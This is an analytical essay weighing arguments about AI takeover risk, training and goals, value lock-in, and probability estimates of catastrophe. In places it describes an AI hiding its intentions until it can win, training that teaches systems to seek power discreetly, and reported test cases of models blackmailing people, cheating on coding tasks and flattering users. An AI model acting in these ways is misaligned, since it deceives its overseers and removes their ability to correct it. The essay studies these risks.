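MIRI suggests picturing a superintelligence as a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as people. Each week would give them nearly two hundred years of thought. MIRI compares fighting them to an eleventh-century army fighting a modern one.

Faster thinking doesn't speed up progress by the same factor, though, because, as MIRI accepts, experiments, factories and deliveries also take time. MIRI expects a superintelligence to avoid some of these delays by planning carefully and by using very small machines or engineered microbes, which can run experiments faster.

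Chess ratings are also based on games in which both players start with the same pieces. A new AI would start with far fewer resources than humanity, and the people around it could cut off its electricity. MIRI answers that the AI wouldn't show its intentions until it could win, and that it would need only one of many plans to work. This is reasonable for a system already connected to much of the economy, but less so for one kept on a few closely watched computers. The claim that a superintelligence will reach its target therefore depends on how many resources and how much access people give it before they notice a problem.

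### Whether training makes goals predictable

Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to argue that training produces unexpected goals. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, they write that evolution gave squirrels an urge to hoard nuts because that was easier than giving them an understanding of winter. It gave our ancestors a taste for sugar, which was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce similar drives, which will no longer lead to what developers want once a system is intelligent enough to find new ways to satisfy those drives.

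Barnett and colleagues reply that training has much finer control than evolution. Natural selection can alter an animal's behaviour only through its genes, which contain none of what the animal learns. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, directly adjusts every weight in the network. They think gradient descent is closer to how a person learns, and that it makes goals fairly predictable. For example, someone who grows up where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral will very probably come to agree.

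Yudkowsky and Soares accept the difference but draw the opposite conclusion. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they argue that evolution made some people truly honest partly because a small genome had no room for a complete guide to lying. Gradient descent can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it can make a system sound friendly without making it friendly. They add that even rerunning evolution from something like a jellyfish would almost certainly not produce human values.

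Each argument covers a different part of the problem. Because developers have fine control over the weights, they have good reason to expect the behaviour they reward in situations like those they train on. But that control doesn't determine which of several internal rules produces the behaviour, as the copies of BERT showed. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that "help the user" and "get the user's approval" fit most of a chatbot's training data equally well.

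Developers can respond by testing situations where the two rules differ, and then training on them too. The essay *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares this to breeding animals. A breeder can watch for an unwanted trait and select against it, which evolution can't do. But breeders can also get the trait they select for along with harm they didn't intend. In Yudkowsky and Soares's own example, breeding chickens for more meat produced some birds that can't walk.

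Selection against a behaviour can also teach a system to hide it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that seeking power often helps a system earn rewards, so penalising it could inadvertently reward seeking power discreetly. MIRI adds that testing a model when it has no real chance to take over reveals little about what it would do if it had one.

Thorstad thinks today's language models have enough moral understanding to make the old examples of misread instructions less worrying. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that the model knows what people mean by such a request, but much weaker evidence of what it would do, since a system can pass an ethics test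 without having the values the test describes.

Yudkowsky and Soares also cite cases of models blackmailing people in tests, cheating on coding tasks and flattering users excessively. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and flattery are very human, so they don't show that AIs have alien drives. A powerful system with the motives of a human tyrant would still be a disaster. But tyrants usually want subjects, so human-like bad motives point towards domination more than extinction.

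There is also some tension in how Yudkowsky and Soares use the flattery. They say theory predicted it decades ago, because training rewards approval. If so, we can use theory to predict at least some of an AI's goals and judge those goals directly, instead of treating all possible goals as equally likely.

### Systems that don't maximise anything

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, doubts that advanced AI will maximise anything. In a 2022 essay on the case for AI risk, she accepts that companies will want systems that get things done. But a system can act as if it had a goal in many situations without ranking all possible futures and pushing for the best one. Most people are like this. They plan a holiday carefully without seeking control over everything that could affect it. Companies might settle for AI that behaves this way because it is useful enough.

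MIRI argues that difficult long-term work requires persistence. A system that runs a large engineering project for years has to anticipate problems, change its plans and carry on, much as Stockfish does when an opponent blocks its attack. MIRI concludes that whatever makes a system good at such work will also make it good at getting round people who interfere.

Both can be right about persistence, because it can be limited to a task. A builder can work stubbornly until the house is finished and then go home. A persistent system is dangerous only if it also has a goal that is never finished, or is willing to harm people to make success slightly more certain. Current models make inconsistent errors, which is a reason to doubt that they have such goals now. But developers are trying to make models more reliable at long tasks, and success would remove much of that reassurance.

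Grace also thinks the argument proves too much, because it would apply to companies, which are more capable than any individual and often have goals that conflict with the public interest, yet haven't destroyed humanity. The comparison helps us judge the claim that any powerful agent with slightly wrong goals is fatal. It is less informative about AI systems that could run the economy alone, because a company is made up of people who need food and air, and it would lose its workers and customers if it poisoned them.

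### Competition without a planner

An outcome can be predictable even if nobody aims for it. For example, competition can remove everything that doesn't spread quickly, and we may be able to predict what remains without knowing what anyone wants.

Robin Hanson applied this reasoning to space colonisation in his 1998 paper "Burning the Cosmic Commons". We can't know what distant colonists would value, but if nobody can travel faster than light, the colonists at the frontier will be descended from those who moved outward fastest, because everyone else will have fallen behind. Hanson used this selection effect to predict how long colonists would stay at each stop, how many new ships they would launch and how fast the ships would fly. The prediction covers only the frontier, and colonists who stayed behind could live quite differently.

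Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023) that AI systems could evolve in a similar way. Natural selection needs variation, inheritance, and traits that affect how often something is copied. AI systems vary, developers build new ones from those that succeeded, and companies and armies will use whichever give them an advantage. Hendrycks expects this to favour systems that are selfish and good at gaining influence, even if nobody wants that.

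How quickly this would happen depends on how much good behaviour costs. Suppose half of an economy consists of AI-run firms that grow by 10% a year, and the other half consists of firms that grow by 9% because they spend money on human welfare. The second group has 29% of the economy after 100 years and 1% after 500. If the same growth rates applied each week, its share would fall to 1% in less than ten years. A law that required every firm to pay the same cost would stop the selection by removing the difference in growth. Buyers can also select for obedience and safety, at least while people are the buyers. The forecast therefore requires competition that nobody can regulate, and enough time for small advantages to build up.

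"Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes another way for people to lose control without any AI trying to take it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI fills more of these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to people. A state funded by taxes on AI companies, for example, depends less on its citizens' consent. Each loss of influence makes the next one harder to resist, because people with less money have less political power to protect their income.

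Critics reply that people would still own property and could vote, and that AI systems which serve them faithfully could warn them about the trend and help them organise against it. This objection is serious if most people have such systems before they lose their influence, but weaker if a few companies or governments control the best ones. The argument also leads to a wider outcome class than the book's, because people without influence might be poor, comfortable or dead, and we can't tell which from competition alone.

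Another reason for caution is that evolution in the bacteria experiments repeated itself most reliably in large populations under constant conditions. There are only a handful of AI companies, and the laws governing them are changing, so early history could matter more for them than for bacteria in a flask.

### Which premises carry the conclusion

The claim about steering is the easiest of the book's claims to support, if we accept that the system has a stable goal and a large enough advantage. Ashby's limit on regulators counts only weakly against it, because many real obstacles are less strict than the rules of a game, and many different plans could cause extinction as a side effect.

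The test for early accidents is less favourable to the book. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that small differences in training could lead to very different goals. This path dependence is compatible with a single end only if nearly all those goals lead there. If 30% of likely goals included a decent future for people, accidents in training would decide whether humanity survived.

Repeated attempts could still make the outcome fairly predictable. If five superintelligences each independently have a 30% chance of a fatal goal, the chance that at least one has such a goal is 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%. But the first one might prevent the others from being built or protect people from them, so the outcome could depend heavily on which came first.

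A review of the book in Lawfare, a law and national security publication, identifies three questions the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. The first matters most, because theorems about random goals can't answer it. The book's conclusion requires that training nearly always produce goals that are both hard to satisfy and almost indifferent to people. The evidence about training supports a real risk of unintended goals, but I don't think it supports the claim that training would produce goals like these nearly every time.

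The case is stronger for a wider class of outcomes, in which people permanently lose control of their future. Goals that stop short of killing everyone could cause this, and so could competition between systems that have no such goal.

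## Find the point after which the outcome is fixed

If people permanently lost control of the future, whatever took over could have any of many goals. A strong optimiser would correct accidents that pushed it off its target, whichever target it happened to have. The outcome would therefore depend less on accidents after the target was set and more on the events that selected it.

### Three goals and one choice

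Suppose that one of three goals will take hold in the world's most powerful institutions, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and will then persist. Before the choice, the uncertainty about which goal will direct the far future is

H = 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 1.49 bits.

If an accident before the goal is chosen moves ten percentage points of probability from the first goal to the third, it changes the far future in one history out of ten. If the same accident happens a year later, after the choice, it has almost no effect on the far future.

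This depends on the goal persisting. Suppose instead that each century brings a 1% chance of an upheaval, after which a new contest picks a goal at the original odds. The chance of getting through 10,000 years without an upheaval is only 37%. By then, someone who knows that the first goal won the original contest has 1.21 bits of uncertainty about which goal prevails. After 100,000 years, knowing which goal won the original contest is practically useless.

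It's also possible that people or AIs with any of the three goals would think their way to the same values in the end.

| What happens after the choice | Uncertainty about the far future before the choice | Uncertainty after it |
|---|---|---|
| The goal persists | 1.49 bits | About 0 |
| Upheavals keep replacing it | 1.49 bits | 1.49 bits |
| Every goal develops into the same one | 0, if we know which one | 0 |

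### Keeping a goal for a million years

In *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible for a goal to persist for millions of years. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They focus on whether such persistence is feasible and say much less about how likely it is.

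The first step is to preserve the goal exactly. Some values have survived in writing for thousands of years, but we can't ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought of gene editing. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing the goal as a mind that could judge situations nobody foresaw, either an emulated human brain or an AI that has studied the goal in detail.

Copying protects such a mind from random damage. If each copy of a bit has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a majority vote among three copies is wrong with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. With five copies, this falls to about 0.001%. The errors wouldn't be independent if a meteorite hit a building that held all the copies, so the institution would keep them in many places.

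The next step, keeping the AI systems loyal to the goal, is harder. An AI has to learn about the world, and what it learns might change the concepts that define its goal. For example, a system that protects democracy might come to understand the word differently once voters can copy themselves. Finnveden and colleagues propose resetting systems often to a thoroughly tested version, and using copies that have learned less to supervise those that have learned more. For important decisions, the institution would start several fresh copies of the original and give each the same arguments in a different order. If the copies disagreed, something other than the merits of the arguments had probably swayed them.

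Extra copies help less against bad arguments than against damaged data. If there is a 0.1% chance that one persuasive argument corrupts every copy, adding copies cannot bring the risk below 0.1%. Finnveden and colleagues answer that a cautious enough institution could avoid dangerous arguments, if necessary by stopping all progress in philosophy.

Developers would also first have to give the AI the intended goal. This would be easier for a dominant institution than it is for today's companies, because human-level systems would be enough and the institution could use slow, expensive methods without worrying about competitors.

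The last step is to resist outside disturbance. An institution with uncontested military and economic power could keep everything it needs in many parts of the world, and its AI systems could run on nuclear power if an asteroid impact darkened the sky for years. It could also assign an AI to watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that renting hardware with about the computing power of a human brain cost $10 an hour in 2022. At that rate, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost $700 trillion a year, several times the world's income. But the price of computation has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, and the institution might need to watch only for people building weapons of mass destruction, organising a rival power or leaving for space.

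Even very small risks add up over such long periods. A million years is 10,000 centuries, so for an even chance of lasting that long, the risk of failure p in each century must satisfy

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.5,

which gives p ≈ 0.00007, or about 0.007%.

| Risk of failure per century | Period with an even chance of survival |
|---|---|
| 10% | 660 years |
| 1% | 6,900 years |
| 0.1% | 69,000 years |
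| 0.01% | 690,000 years |
| 0.007% | About 1 million years |

Toby Ord has estimated the existential risk from natural disasters at about 0.01% this century. That alone exceeds the allowance, so the institution would need better protection from nature than humanity has now.

Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since a civilisation could achieve that by stagnating. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. They consider the arguments about storage and defence solid, but are less sure about loyalty, because they can't show they have found every source of drift. Nobody has built anything like this institution, so we have no measurement of its risk of failure.

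### MacAskill's case for lasting effects

The philosopher William MacAskill extends this argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He looks for events that could easily go either way and whose effects would last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime and predictably change how good the future is. He thinks several such events are fairly likely within our lifetimes, because AGI could bring many new technologies within years or decades. Each would remove something that has kept societies changing.

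| Development | Source of change that it would remove |
|---|---|
| AI systems enforce a constitution | Officials and soldiers who change sides |
| Leaders live indefinitely or copy themselves | Death and succession |
| People choose the preferences of new beings | New generations with different values |
| People edit their own beliefs and preferences | Changes of mind |
| Inventors run out of major discoveries | Technologies that shift power |
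| One country or group dominates the world | Foreign rivals |
| Defence becomes much easier than attack | Conquest |

MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse add in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could let countries make commitments they can never revoke, such as a promise to retaliate against an attack even if doing so would greatly harm them.

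The evidence on how much leaders' deaths change regimes is mixed. According to Finnveden and colleagues, the economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Longer lives would therefore probably do little to prolong a regime that remained vulnerable to coups and invasions.

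MacAskill also argues that a regime doesn't need all these technologies at the start. It might secure its power for ten years, use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Seventeen stages add up to more than a million years. A regime with a 90% chance of surviving each stage has only a 17% chance of surviving all of them, but at 99% per stage the chance is 84%. If the risk of losing power starts at 10% and halves at every stage, the chance of surviving them all is 81%. A regime can therefore start out fairly insecure and still last if it becomes safer quickly enough.

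He estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking control from people. We can see what this means by giving the three goals in the model values of 100, 50 and 0. The average value is 65 and the variance is

0.5 × 35² + 0.3 × 15² + 0.2 × 65² = 1,525.

If there is a one-in-three chance that a goal takes hold permanently this century, and otherwise we learn nothing, the expected variance falls to two-thirds of 1,525, or about 1,017. It could fall by the same amount if some features of the future were certain to become permanent while others stayed open. MacAskill's figure is a personal judgement, and we can't tell from it which of these two cases to expect.

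### The objection that effects wash out

Many people doubt that anything we do now, other than preventing extinction, will predictably affect the distant future. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, writes that the effects of our actions often fade within years, and are even more likely to fade over centuries. (Longtermists give great weight to effects on the very distant future.) She accepts that AI might make leaders immortal, but points out that new technologies have often upset the balance of power and that AI would produce many of them.

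MacAskill replies that a roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins, but the ball always ends up in one slot. This shows that past upheaval doesn't guarantee future upheaval. But a roulette wheel stops because of friction, so the comparison works only if something will also slow the changes in society. MacAskill has to use his list of developments to show that something will.

He also questions whether extinction is a special case. If humans died out, he thinks it more than 50% likely that another species on Earth would eventually build a civilisation, and about 50% likely that aliens would settle our part of space if no other species did. If both chances are 50%, space would stay empty in only a quarter of cases where humans die out. Preventing extinction would then mostly determine who builds the future. AI that disempowered humanity would probably also build its own civilisation, so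 anyone who wants to prevent this for the sake of the distant future is already judging one civilisation against another.

A commenter on Hutchinson's post added that preventing extinction today has an enormous long-term effect only if the later risk of extinction becomes very low. If that risk stayed at 1% a century, preventing extinction now would gain humanity about 10,000 years on average. Spreading through space might reduce the risk, but it might also help ideas and social structures to survive.

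In the same discussion, MacAskill gave a probability of over 50% that some event by 2100 will meaningfully affect the long-term value of civilisation, though he thinks a predictable effect is less likely. The blog post *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) disputes an underlying claim from one of his books, that society is malleable early in its history and becomes rigid later, like cooling glass. There are historical examples on both sides. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, but the American constitution has preserved some of its founders' values for over two centuries.

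### Drift, distance and self-modification

Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that immortality doesn't make values stable. Companies, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values often change. Software can also last indefinitely, but it gradually stops working well. Hanson also expects any civilisation from Earth to face alien competitors in about a billion years.

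The resets that Finnveden and colleagues propose partly solve this problem by letting an institution consult an unchanged copy of the original AI system, which no company has been able to do with its founder. But they work only if the institution checks against the right version. Suppose an AI system repeatedly designs its own successor, and each version's values differ from the previous version's by 1% in a random direction. After 10,000 versions, the typical total change is 1% × √10,000 = 100%, although no single step looked alarming. Comparing the latest version with the stored original would reveal the drift, but the original might not be able to tell whether its successor has become corrupt or has learned something true.

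Distance makes checking harder, because a message to a settlement 1,000 light years away can't get a reply for 2,000 years. Finnveden and colleagues think each settlement could keep to the original goal by carrying a copy of it and rules for settling any differences. But if 1,000 settlements each have an independent 0.007% risk of drifting per century, there is an even chance that at least one will drift within 1,000 years.

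One such failure matters more if the settlement spreads faster than the others, as in Hanson's argument about the frontier of space colonisation. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* similarly argued that natural selection would resume among long-lasting institutions with conflicting values. MacAskill would answer that settlements may be much easier to defend than to attack, so the original owners could keep what they have. That has only been true for limited periods on Earth. Hutchinson adds that faster ships might overtake the first ones, in which case the first wave of settlement wouldn't decide who owns what.

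These objections count more against a forecast that one set of values will control everything forever than against a forecast that early choices will have large, lasting effects.

### Whether reflection leads to the same values

If every powerful agent would reach the same values by thinking carefully, we could predict the outcome without knowing who will win the early contests. MacAskill and Moorhouse report in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025) that a surprising number of people believe something like this, and think that even if one person ruled the world, the future would have quite a good chance of being close to the best possible.

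MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against this view in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). People now agree that health and wealth are good partly because both help with almost any goal. That agreement may end once technology lets people pursue their ultimate aims directly, since a life designed for maximum pleasure might look nothing like one designed to satisfy as many preferences as possible. We have also done very little moral reflection so far, and small differences in our views could grow as we do more. Similarly, two people who set off from the same place in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles.

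The argument doesn't depend on whether there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. If there are, people might learn them without caring, or avoid learning them because they don't want to change. If there aren't, it's hard to see why people who start with different intuitions and reflect in different ways would end up agreeing. Even two people who want to maximise pleasure would still have to agree on which experiences are best and what kind of brain produces them most efficiently.

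One commenter on the summary, who was more hopeful, suggested that richer and happier people have more time to think about ethics, and that a minority who sincerely look for moral truth could slowly pull everyone else in the right direction. Moorhouse replied that ethics competes with other leisure activities even among the very rich, and that the most persuasive ideas may not be the best ones. According to *Convergence and Compromise*, billionaires give away only about 6% of what their wealth could earn in a year.

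The commenter is right that a weak pull can be enough to bring different starting points together. In the noisy feedback system described earlier, removing 1% of the deviation at each step leaves less than 1% of any difference between two starting points after 500 steps. So the important question is whether anything pulls all reflective agents towards the same place, and we can learn little about that from moral agreement today.

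Even if such a pull exists, people need time to reflect before they make permanent choices. Finnveden and colleagues accept that all institutions that take philosophy seriously might eventually converge. In that case, only institutions that refused to reflect could preserve a wide variety of values. Hanson warns that a central power strong enough to give humanity time for reflection might make its own values permanent.

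Agents with different values could also compromise. For example, environmentalists might keep the Earth while people who want to create as much happiness as possible settle distant galaxies. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that different groups might divide space roughly in proportion to their power when settlement begins. The future would then contain a mixture of goals, and early bargaining could fix each group's share as firmly as one group's victory would fix a single goal.

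### Signs that a point of no return is near

Regimes have fallen because of foreign intervention, succession, new technology and rebellion. Finnveden and colleagues use this history to explain why AI could make future regimes more stable, but it also suggests some warning signs. One is AI systems replacing the soldiers, police and officials who could refuse an order, especially if those systems answer to one person. Another is that no outside power is left that could intervene. A regime that uses each term in office to make its next term longer and safer may be approaching the point where it can stay in power indefinitely.

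Loss of human skills could be a less obvious sign of this point. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that once the capacity of human institutions falls below some threshold, rebuilding it means competing with AI systems for investment. A government could test for this loss by running a tax office or court without AI for a week each year and recording whether the work gets harder from year to year.

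Public opinion might also change less freely. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) presents a model in which values chosen by AI developers draw different subcultures together, and warns that society's norms may change more slowly as a result. The risk is greater in networks where a few people have very many connections. The result is theoretical, but researchers could check it by comparing how quickly opinions change among people who use AI heavily and similar people who don't.

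None of these signs gives an exact date. In the three-goal model, the leading goal's probability might rise from 50% to 80%, then 95%, then 99%. Someone who considers the outcome fixed at 95% will put the point of no return earlier than someone who waits for 99%. Finnveden and colleagues note that a society might gradually become more certain of its values over hundreds of years, with no sharp point at which those values become permanent.

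People may also recognise the decisive event only afterwards, because its effects depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may turn out to have shaped the very distant future, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AI-enforced institutions on their ideas. Even then, the founders would have influenced the outcome without fixing it, since a great deal could still have gone differently in the eighteenth century, but the two are easy to confuse in hindsight.

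After the point has passed, the people living under the new arrangement may not notice or object, particularly if someone has designed their preferences. A long period without change is also weak evidence that the outcome is fixed. About 230 centuries without a failure would favour a failure risk of 0.007% a century over one of 1% by only 10 to 1. To find out sooner, people would have to examine who could still reverse the outcome, and whether they would want to.

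## Assign a probability and revise it as evidence arrives

If people may recognise a point of no return only after passing it, they have to act earlier, based on a probability. Published probabilities of catastrophe from AI range from a few per cent to over 90%, even among people who have read each other's arguments closely. The estimates differ partly because people set up the calculation differently.

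### Counting steps and counting routes

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion, make plans, and understand how they could gain power over people. He set out six premises that together lead to catastrophe and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

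| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
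| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

An existential catastrophe is roughly an event that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. None of the six premises looks far-fetched, but all of them have to be true, and multiplying their probabilities gives 5.1%.

Nate Soares argues that survival, rather than catastrophe, requires many conditions to hold. A leading developer needs enough time to make its system safe, researchers have to spot every fatal problem in advance, managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones, and nobody can leak the technology to someone less careful. He therefore considers catastrophe the default outcome.

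Both methods multiply probabilities, so whichever outcome requires many things to happen comes out as unlikely. If catastrophe takes six steps, each with a probability of 0.8, its probability is 0.8⁶ = 0.26. If there are instead eight independent routes to catastrophe, each with a probability of 0.2, humanity survives only by avoiding all eight. The probability of that is 0.8⁸ = 0.17, so the probability of catastrophe is 0.83.

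The figure of 0.83 depends heavily on the routes being independent. If a single cause determines whether the eight routes are all open or all closed, the probability of catastrophe is 0.2. Someone who gives each of these two cases a 50% chance should put the probability at 0.52.

MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that AI could quickly outperform people in science and engineering by any of many routes. AI systems could have several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, and any one of them might be enough. But the routes aren't fully independent, because they all require researchers to first find out how to train a system that can do original science at all. If that takes a century, every route will take at least that long.

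To decide which way to count, we can imagine each item on the list failing while the others hold. If the outcome could still happen, the item isn't a necessary step. Carlsmith's second premise isn't strictly necessary, since someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity. Some of Soares's requirements aren't either. For example, a good enough technical solution might make up for poor coordination between companies.

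Soares accepts this, and also that his requirements are correlated, because a civilisation competent enough to meet one would be more likely to meet the others. Adding requirements can therefore lower the estimated chance of survival only so far. If there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent enough to meet every requirement, its chance of survival is at least 10%, however long the list.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

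In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver reasoned that Trump had to pass six stages and had at best a 50% chance at each, and 0.5⁶ is 1.6%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them and prediction markets put his chance at 75%. Multiplying Silver's estimates for the last two stages would have put it at 25% at most.

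Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy, and Jeff Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), describes it as "a way to screw up predictive modeling". The online entry *Multiple stage fallacy* accepts that a low figure may have been reasonable in August 2015. Silver's more likely error was to assume that if Trump passed the first four stages, he would still have only a 50% chance at the fifth.

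Suppose a candidate must pass six stages. There is a 90% chance that he is weak and passes each stage with probability 0.4, and a 10% chance that he is strong and passes each with probability 0.9. His chance of passing the first stage is 45%, and multiplying six such chances gives 0.8%. But each pass is evidence that he is strong. If he passes four stages, the chance that he is strong rises to 74%, and his chance of passing the fifth is 77%. The correct chance of passing all six is 5.7%, about seven times the first answer. Forecasters who know to revise the later chances in this way can still set them too low, because imagining four surprising victories changes their minds less than seeing them would.

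People also tend to avoid extreme probabilities. If each of six steps is really 95% likely, all six will happen 74% of the time, but a cautious forecaster who gives each step 80% will get 26%. A sceptic can make the answer as low as he likes by adding steps. The last error is to treat a step as necessary when the outcome can happen without it. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage, so the convention fight that Silver had listed as the sixth never took place.

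Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use the method, which he calls "a doomed methodology". Carlsmith discusses this criticism and replies that an argument with only a few premises can hide how many things have to go right. He adds that a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better, and that some outcomes really do require many conditions. As a check, he merged his six premises into three and got almost the same answer, but he considers this weak evidence because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six.

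He accepts that catastrophe could come by routes his premises leave out, and would add a percentage point or two for them. When he used low and high estimates for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his own estimate to over 10%.

Multiplying conditional probabilities is a rule of probability theory, so it can't itself be a fallacy. Carlsmith's probabilities are explicitly conditional, so the charge against him is only as strong as the argument that particular numbers are too low. Yudkowsky's advice has a drawback, since people who skip the multiplication also make mistakes. The blog Farnam Street quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who reports that people tend to overestimate the chance that several events will all happen, because they start from the chance of a single event and don't adjust it enough.

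*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* points out that counting routes has its own version of the fallacy. Suppose eight independent routes to catastrophe each have a 5% chance, but a forecaster assigns each 20% because that feels modest. The forecaster then puts the chance of catastrophe at 83%, when the right answer is 34%. Someone who wants a high estimate can also list more routes, just as easily as a sceptic can list more steps to get a low one.

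A sensible precaution is to estimate the outcome directly as well as by multiplying the probabilities of the steps. If the two answers differ by a factor of ten, at least one is badly wrong, and looking for the step that caused the gap is usually more informative than averaging the answers.

### Where Carlsmith and Soares differ

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares assigned his own probabilities to Carlsmith's three-premise version, so we can see how much of the disagreement comes from how the premises are counted.

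| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% |
| The unsafe ones disempower humanity | 20% | 95% |
| All three | 5% | 77% |

Carlsmith and Soares both multiplied probabilities for the same three premises, so the method can't explain the difference. Timing explains little of it, because using Soares's figure for the first premise would only raise Carlsmith's estimate from 5% to 6%. If we assume that such systems become feasible, Carlsmith's estimate of catastrophe is 7% and Soares's is 90%.

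Soares thought his 77% was probably too low, partly because he suspected he had fallen for the multiple-stage fallacy himself. Most of his hope in this calculation came from the possibility of having more time than he expected.

Soares and Carlsmith differ most over the last premise. Soares expects ability to rise in jumps. He says he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours of work by six-year-olds. Carlsmith found that example fairly persuasive, but pointed out that many technologies that seem to either work or not still improve gradually. The first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and crossing the Atlantic took many more years of development. If dangerous abilities arrive gradually, people will probably see smaller failures first and have time to respond, which is one reason Carlsmith's figure is so much lower.

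### Doubt about the argument itself

A probability that comes out of an argument assumes that the argument is sound. Suppose an argument makes catastrophe 95% likely, but we are only 70% sure that it is sound, and we would put the risk at 20% if it weren't. Our probability should be

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.725,

or about 73%. Improving the argument until it implies certain catastrophe would only raise this to 76%. Becoming 80% sure that it is sound would raise it to 80%. So once an argument already has a strong conclusion, time spent checking its assumptions does more for the forecast than time spent strengthening the conclusion.

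To get above 90% with these figures, we would need to be at least 93% sure that the argument is sound. People who put the probability of extinction above 90% must therefore be extremely confident in their premises about AI goals, or believe that the danger would be nearly as great even if those premises were wrong.

Doubt can also raise a low estimate. Someone who is 70% sure of an argument that puts the probability at 5%, and who would otherwise say 20%, should say 9.5%. In both cases the estimate moves towards the fallback, which should be the probability we would assign if we learned only that the argument had failed. The fallback therefore needs as much thought as the argument. A common mistake is to treat a failed argument for catastrophe as proof of safety, which sets the fallback to zero.

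Carlsmith mentions two doubts of this kind. His picture of the future feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects such pictures are usually wrong. He also discusses the subject mostly with friends and colleagues who are unusually worried about it. Soares gets most of his hope from the possibility of a surprise he hasn't thought of, which is a form of doubt about his own model, although surprises can also make things worse.

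It's hard to say how sure we should be of an abstract argument about a new technology, and past forecasts don't give us a probability. But we can ask how often careful critics have found a serious gap in it, and whether its supporters predicted anything that its critics didn't.

### Does a theory of the end have to predict the middle?

Matthew Barnett complains that researchers at MIRI rarely make new predictions about what will happen before an AI catastrophe. Yudkowsky answers that endpoints are easier to predict than intermediate points. Barnett thinks there is no good reason to reverse the usual pattern in forecasting, where we can predict three days ahead better than ten.

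Others in the discussion replied with examples such as the climate in 2100, chemical reactions and radioactive atoms. Barnett agreed that an end is sometimes easier to predict than the middle. But we know from both theory and experiment that a chemical mixture will settle into a particular state, and he had seen no comparable reason to expect the world to do the same after advanced AI, whatever route people took to building it. Even if the world did settle, he would want more evidence that its final state contained no humans.

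Another participant took a middle position, that a sound theory of the outcome usually lets us predict some of what happens along the way, though not all of it. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky next month, even if she can't say what colour it is. Someone who expects an epidemic to infect millions within five months should also have a rough figure for the second month, though perhaps no idea how hard it will be to make a vaccine. Climate scientists' models also cover 2040 and 2070, not just 2100.

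This seems right for most good theories, because whatever produces the end is usually at work earlier too. For example, the orbit that leads to the impact also determines next month's position. But there are exceptions. One reply was that people guessed centuries before the aeroplane that humans could fly, because birds could. That guess was correct, even though people couldn't use it to reliably predict the first machines. Early designs wrongly copied birds' wings.

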